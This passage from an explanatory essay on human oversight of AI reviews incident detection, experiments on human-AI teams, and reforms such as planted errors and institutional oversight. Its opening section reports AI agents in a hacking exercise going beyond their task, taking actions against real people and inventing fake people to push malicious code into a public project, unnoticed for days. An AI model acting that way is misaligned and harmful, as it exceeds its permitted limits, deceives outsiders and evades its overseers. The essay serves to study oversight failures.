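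After the attack, Hugging Face used the logs to reconstruct some 17,600 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. At 15 seconds each, a person would need more than 73 hours to read them once. Hugging Face published the reconstruction on 27 July and later corrected its account of how long the attack had lasted and which datasets it had affected, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The logs made it possible to establish who was responsible, which matters for accountability, but they could not have stopped the attack because nobody was reading them at the time.

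An Australian case took longer to surface. OpenAI learned only in August that a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, had been accessed in June, so at least a month passed before the company knew, despite any monitoring in place.

### The maintainer who refused the code

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a similar incident and detected it sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

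In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to push for accepting it. The project's maintainer, who decides which contributions to include, rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

The activity started on 25 July, but AISI staff learned of it only on the morning of 28 July, when a security system flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. They began to review the agent's work within minutes and shut down every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general network security because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise itself. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

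The circumstances help explain why the maintainer succeeded where most of Anthropic's testers failed. The testers were approving commands, dozens at a time, from an agent that was supposed to be helping them. The maintainer was reviewing a stranger's contribution as an established part of the job, had no stake in accepting it, and could simply refuse. However, one refusal doesn't establish a detection rate, and a less careful maintainer might have accepted the code. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

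These tests do not measure how often agents attack strangers in ordinary use. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do in the worst case. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible without breaking the rules. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, and it does not yet know to what extent the agents took the exercise to be fictional.

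The detection times are more relevant to ordinary use, although they come from only a few cases. Both organisations employ security specialists and knew they were testing agents for dangerous abilities, but they took days to notice that the agents were acting against outsiders. Hugging Face and the maintainer had to protect themselves in the meantime. A company that runs agents for routine office work has less reason to expect an attack and will probably watch less closely. Its agents will normally have their safeguards switched on, which makes an attack less likely but would not help the company notice one sooner if the safeguards failed.

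## Which changes to human review have been tested

Researchers have tried to improve human review by changing what reviewers see, which cases they get and how their employer organises the job. Most of these changes have helped only slightly or only in some studies. The most encouraging evidence is for giving reviewers fewer cases and choosing those where the system is likely to be wrong. Some scholars conclude that better reviewers will not be enough, and that organisations should have to show that oversight works before they use a system.

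### What more than a hundred experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people, AI, and the two together did the same task, and they gave 370 comparisons. The paper put these on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. A *g* of zero means no difference, and about 0.5 counts as medium.

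People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, plausible range −0.39 to −0.07). The second result varied a great deal with the task and with whether people or AI were better at it.

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better than AI | 0.46 |
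| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | 0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |

In one set of experiments, people used the same screen and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. With photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI. This fits Bainbridge's argument that a human check is weakest when an organisation automates a job because the machine does it better.

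Average accuracy is a demanding test of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effectiveness. At the first, a person takes over when the system fails. At the second, the person detects wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. Only the third, synergy, requires people and AI together to do better than either alone. A reviewer who stops a few disastrous outputs may be worth having even if they lower average accuracy. But an organisation that promises fewer errors has to compare its results with reviewers to those of the system alone.

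More recent AI has not changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the earlier review for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so the figures may contain errors. They do agree with the earlier review, which covered almost entirely different studies.

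### Why people make reliable systems worse

The arithmetic in the opening section shows that reviewers can worsen a reliable system's results by overriding it occasionally. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, which draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger and colleagues about highly reliable systems, suggests three reasons people intervene too much. They underestimate the system's accuracy, even when they have seen the statistics. They trust human judgment more than a machine's. Above all, they want to contribute something, because approving every output feels wrong when they have to answer for the decision. If so, making reviewers more accountable could lead them to override more correct outputs.

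Telling reviewers how reliable a system is doesn't solve the problem. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber had 36 people use a system to look for financial fraud, and either told them it was 100, 90 or 80 percent reliable or told them nothing about its reliability. Only people who believed the system was perfect followed it systematically. Someone who knows that a system is 90 percent reliable still doesn't know which of its outputs are wrong.

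In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people used software to help them decide whether two photographs showed the same face. Those who trusted the software gained more from it but also seemed to accept more of its mistakes. On average, both those who trusted it and those who didn't remained less accurate than the software alone.

### Seven changes and their costs

Each change that researchers and employers have tried is meant to strengthen at least one of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out.

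| Change | Condition it mainly serves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the output | Epistemic access | The reviewer works through every case in full |
| Explaining the output | Epistemic access | Reading time, and explanations that make errors persuasive |
| Planting known errors | Self-control | Time spent on false cases, which must never take effect |
| Showing how certain the system is | Epistemic access | Less scrutiny of errors the system is sure about |
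| Sending only doubtful cases to a person | Self-control | Nobody sees the errors among the other cases |
| More time and smaller caseloads | Self-control and epistemic access | More staff |
| Redesigning the job and the interface | Fitting intentions and epistemic access | Design work and working time |

None of the seven changes gives reviewers causal power. A Polish counsellor who feared getting into trouble for changing a profile would still have feared it if the screen had shown a better explanation, and only the employer or the legislator could have removed that fear.

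### Judging before seeing the output

Having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's is the form of cognitive forcing that did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound experiment. Faas and colleagues cite an argument by Baum and Laux that seems to support this practice. Baum and Laux argue that people can assess a system effectively only if their judgment is at least partly independent of it.

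*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a set of face-matching experiments, found that people did much worse when the AI was wrong. It mentions two earlier studies in which people were less likely to follow wrong advice if they made their own judgment before seeing it, but calls this evidence preliminary.

All of this evidence comes from experiments. In Sweden's breast screening trial, radiologists read each scan before turning on the AI's marks, but the trial tested the whole procedure, so the effect of this step alone is unknown.

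Judging first would also use up much of the time that AI saves. German radiologists spent 28 seconds less on scans that the software had tagged as normal than on other scans. Reading 1,000 of those tagged scans without the tags might take each radiologist up to eight hours longer. A hospital might accept this to preserve its doctors' skills, but the evidence doesn't yet show that judging first would catch more errors.

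### Explanations, and finding out who was right

An explanation shows the reviewer what an output is based on, for example by listing the factors that lowered a credit score. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Their newer review links explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but that comparison does not show whether people correct the AI or just follow it more closely.

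Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a reason for the disappointing results. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that people typically did about 30 tasks in one session, without practice or feedback on whether they were right. Only ten of the papers included such feedback, without which a reviewer cannot tell a sound explanation from a merely convincing one.

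When people received explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people received both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.3), but it rests on only 24 comparisons and the plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. None of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, and those that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues therefore ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

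The finding is plausible, but recruiters and bail judges could seldom benefit from it, because they rarely learn whether they were right. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that late or unreliable feedback can hinder learning. An organisation can avoid this problem by giving reviewers some cases whose answers it already knows.

### Planting known errors

Besides measuring the detection rate, planted errors may train reviewers if the organisation tells them which ones they missed.

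*EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could catch errors planted in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 percent of errors that were two points off, 41 percent of those three points off and 55 percent of those four points off, which were the largest.

By the inequality in the opening section, reviewers with these rates reduce errors only if the system is wrong in more than about 18 percent of cases. The true threshold is probably higher, because the experts had more than two ratings to choose from. An organisation that knew the threshold for its own reviewers could decide whether to train them, give them different cases or stop using them as a check.

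The evidence that planted errors make people more careful is weaker. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw an agent whose work sometimes contained a subtle defect. They resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but 1 of 11 when it had done one task correctly since that failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest an organisation would have to plant errors often to keep people alert. Participants were also highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the previous round's results did not correct this, so feedback may need to be more forceful than a list of past mistakes.

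A general warning that the AI can be wrong takes much less effort, but it doesn't help people find specific errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that warnings helped non-experts in experiments with a simulated medical task. In the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, experienced professionals were warned about a discriminatory system but still followed it as often as a fair one.

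Planting errors in real work takes care, because a planted refusal of benefits must never reach the claimant, and in child protection even a brief false alarm could divert staff from a real one. Using old cases with known answers is safer.

### Showing how certain the system is

A system can give an estimate of how likely each output is to be right, which is more useful for a single decision than the system's overall accuracy. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* found that people underused a sensitive warning system and overused a poor one. It suggests graded warnings so that users can decide case by case.

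The changes tested so far have had unimpressive results. In the 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from displaying the AI's confidence. Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of confidence scores and of training overseers as inconsistent. One explanation is that people find percentages hard to use, so In-Mind proposes simple categories such as low, medium and high.

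Confidence estimates help reviewers only if they are accurate. Estimates that are the same for right and wrong answers don't help, and estimates that are highest for wrong answers do harm. An organisation can also use accurate estimates to decide which outputs a person should see at all.

### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

Under this arrangement, a person decides the cases the system marks as doubtful, and the system decides the rest. The benefit can be large even if reviewers do not improve. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 yes/no decisions and marks 100 of the decisions as doubtful, including 35 of the errors. Suppose also that reviewers, like the experts who rated teaching videos, catch 44 percent of wrong outputs and override 10 percent of correct ones.

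| Arrangement | Errors fixed | Errors made | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| A person reviews all 1,000 | 22 | 95 | 123 |
| A person reviews the 100 doubtful ones | about 15 | about 7 | about 41 |

The same reviewers more than double the number of errors when they review every case, but reduce it by almost a fifth when they review only the doubtful tenth. This is because the system is wrong in 35 percent of the doubtful cases, so a reviewer who overrides it there has a fair chance of being right. In the other cases it is wrong less than 2 percent of the time, so nearly every override introduces an error.

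Sweden's breast screening trial is the best test of a similar arrangement in practice. The AI's score determined which scans a second radiologist read. The trial's success supports giving risky cases more attention, but at least one radiologist still read every scan, so it did not test leaving the rest to the AI alone.

How much reviewing this takes depends on more than the system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI agents whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To be reliable in 76 percent of tasks, one needed 39.2 percent human review and the other 29.6 percent. A buyer who compared only their accuracy might have chosen the one that needed a third more reviewing.

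Reviewers who check only the cases that AI flags can miss errors in the others. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) examined this risk in a simulation of SNAP, the American food benefit programme. It assumed that AI flagged 80 percent of the errors it could detect and that reviewers corrected 80 percent of those. If AI flagged only 60 percent, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 met it if they also kept up their ordinary reviews. With perfect detection, the numbers were 21 and 27. If those assumptions are roughly right, agencies should keep checking some of the cases that AI does not flag.

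People and AI can also each do different parts of a task, instead of each handling different cases. A doctor might talk to the patient while software measures the scan. Only three experiments in the 2024 review assigned subtasks in advance, too few to show an effect. In the newer review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that some division of labour was associated with better joint results (*p* = 0.031), but they call this analysis exploratory, and the studies may have differed in other respects.

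### More time and fewer cases

Overworked reviewers would probably ask for smaller caseloads first, but this is the change researchers have tested least. Rieger and Manzey (2020) note earlier research suggesting that time pressure may lead people to rely more on automated advice. However, there seems to be no trial that randomly gave some reviewers a smaller caseload and counted how many more errors they caught.

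Other evidence suggests that reviewers need enough time, but that time alone is not sufficient. The Polish counsellors' four-minute interviews were clearly too short. But Schlicker and colleagues report that participants in the heart-sound experiment could replay each recording as often as they liked and still gave up correct answers when the AI contradicted them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who found a defect tended to have spent longer on the task. That could mean time helps, or just that people slow down once they suspect something.

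Doubling the time for each case doubles the staff needed, while the benefit is harder to state. An agency that can't afford more staff could spend the same total hours on fewer cases, which is another reason to choose the cases well.

### Redesigning the job and the screen

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three people from psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Each had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades. They also asked for a clear description of their role, insight into how the AI graded, a meaningful contribution to make, and contact with other overseers.

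These requests are sensible, and a bored reviewer who sees no purpose in the job is unlikely to keep the fitting intentions that oversight requires. But participants only said what they wanted, and the workshops did not measure whether these changes would help them catch more errors.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they read an agent's long list of steps. The researchers then designed a screen that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Faster checking saves money, but the added confidence is a drawback because reviewers and everyone who relies on them will trust the results more than they should.

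The only test of such a redesign in everyday work involved eight university tutors who oversaw a learning assistant for three months. After listening to the tutors' complaints, Faas and colleagues made six changes to the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the task more interesting, and a function for sharing examples gave them a sense of working together. The researchers conclude that no interface can remove the tutors' doubt about whether their comments mattered, because their reports were not connected to what the assistant did next. To remove that doubt, an employer would have to act on overseers' reports and tell the overseers what had changed.

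Other researchers have tried to strengthen overseers' motives directly. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) had researchers, students and people at a company write down the risks of an AI system, read them aloud in a circle and choose a recommendation someone else had made. This may well make people think harder about who could be harmed. The three pilots were meant to explore whether such exercises engage people and raise their ethical awareness, so they don't show that participants would later stop more harmful outputs.

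### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green doubts that improving reviewers is the right goal for government algorithms. He argues that people can't reliably do what the policies he surveyed require, and that these policies nevertheless make it acceptable to use faulty algorithms. An agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who has the final say, and can blame that person if something goes wrong.

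*Putting a human in the loop* reports an experiment that supports part of the second claim. Participants chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate. When they had to accept the recommendation, 66 percent chose the algorithm. When they could adjust it, that share rose by seven percentage points. They also felt more confident in their final answers, but accuracy fell, according to the paper's full title. The participants were choosing for themselves, and an agency that buys software has other motives, but the result shows that a human check can make an algorithm more attractive without making its results more accurate.

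The first claim now looks too broad, given how well Colorado's child protection teams used their risk score. Green's proposal is mostly unaffected, because he wants agencies to produce evidence about the specific arrangement they plan to use.

He proposes two stages, which he calls institutional oversight.

1. The agency justifies the algorithm in writing. If it violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or is untrustworthy, the agency must not use it, with or without a reviewer. If people are to oversee it, the agency must show evidence that this oversight works and that the algorithm improves their decisions.
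2. The agency publishes the justification, and may use the algorithm only after the public has reviewed it and approved it through a democratic process.

The welfare schemes in Australia and Poland would have had difficulty at both stages. A written public justification would have made it harder for Australian officials to leave out their lawyers' warning, and for Poland's labour ministry to keep its scoring rules secret. In both countries the main fault was in the rules, which no counsellor or compliance officer could have corrected.

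### Checking the system after it is in use

Green's procedure applies before an algorithm is put into use. Gaube and colleagues focus more on what happens afterwards, and divide oversight into three layers. In *real-time* oversight, a person corrects single outputs, as when a radiologist changes the AI's report on a patient. In *systemic* oversight, developers or other specialists look at many outputs together and retrain or redesign the system if its performance declines. In *compliance* oversight, someone enforces the law and contracts, as when a hospital officer orders retraining after reports from patients.

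The systemic layer can catch malfunctions that a single doctor is likely to miss, which none of the changes to individual review does. But nobody can tell from averages that one patient has refused blood transfusions, so somebody still has to look at individual cases. Gaube and colleagues offer a framework and a template for documenting who does what. They do not report an experiment showing that organisations with three layers suffer fewer harms. Adding layers also gives people more opportunity to assume that somebody else is checking.

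Johann Laux, who also wrote about automation bias in the AI Act, proposes a third approach, which he calls "institutionalised distrust". In an article that *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) cites, he seeks a democratic design for AI governance within the AI Act. As the name suggests, the approach assumes that overseers themselves need checks. Unlike Green's proposal, which would let the public refuse an algorithm altogether, a design within the Act has to work with systems that the Act already allows on the market.

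A legal duty to test overseers could supply the evidence for Green's first stage, produce figures for the systemic layer to monitor, and serve as one of the checks that Laux's approach calls for. Laux and Ruschemeier have said that testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias could be a gold standard. A sensible test would count false overrides as well as missed errors, since reviewers could otherwise pass by rejecting everything.

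### Cost, delay and capacity

How long a test takes depends on what it is meant to show. Suppose an agency has 40 reviewers and 200 old cases with known answers. The outputs are wrong in half the cases, and each case takes two minutes to review. If the reviewers split the cases, the test takes less than seven hours of work in total and gives a rough estimate of the agency's overall detection rate. If every reviewer does all 200, it takes about 267 hours, but the agency also learns which reviewers do well. The longer test suits work where reviewers' skill varies as widely as it did among the American bail judges. Finding 200 cases with known answers may be harder than running the test.

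Delay would have been a benefit for a scheme like Robodebt, but it can also do harm. If the Colorado county had waited for proof that its tool worked, some children might have been injured. That proof came from a trial in which real teams used the tool, so a strict version of Green's rule would prevent agencies from gathering the evidence it requires. Agencies could avoid this by first getting approval for a limited trial with an end date and a published result.

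The most serious objection to the public stage is that a small town has few people who can assess a statistical model, and residents have little time to read a long justification. Residents might also approve a system because a human will review its decisions, which is the reassurance Green distrusts. Their approval would not mean much unless the agency published how many errors its reviewers catch, in terms that residents can understand. Small authorities could share the work of testing, or leave some of it to a regulator, although a reviewer's results in one office may not hold in another with twice the caseload.

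No government appears to have adopted Green's two stages in full, or a general rule that overseers must pass a test of whether they catch known errors. The EU's AI Act requires overseers to have competence and training, but it sets no minimum detection rate and does not require public approval. The technical standards under the Act could still include tests of overseers.
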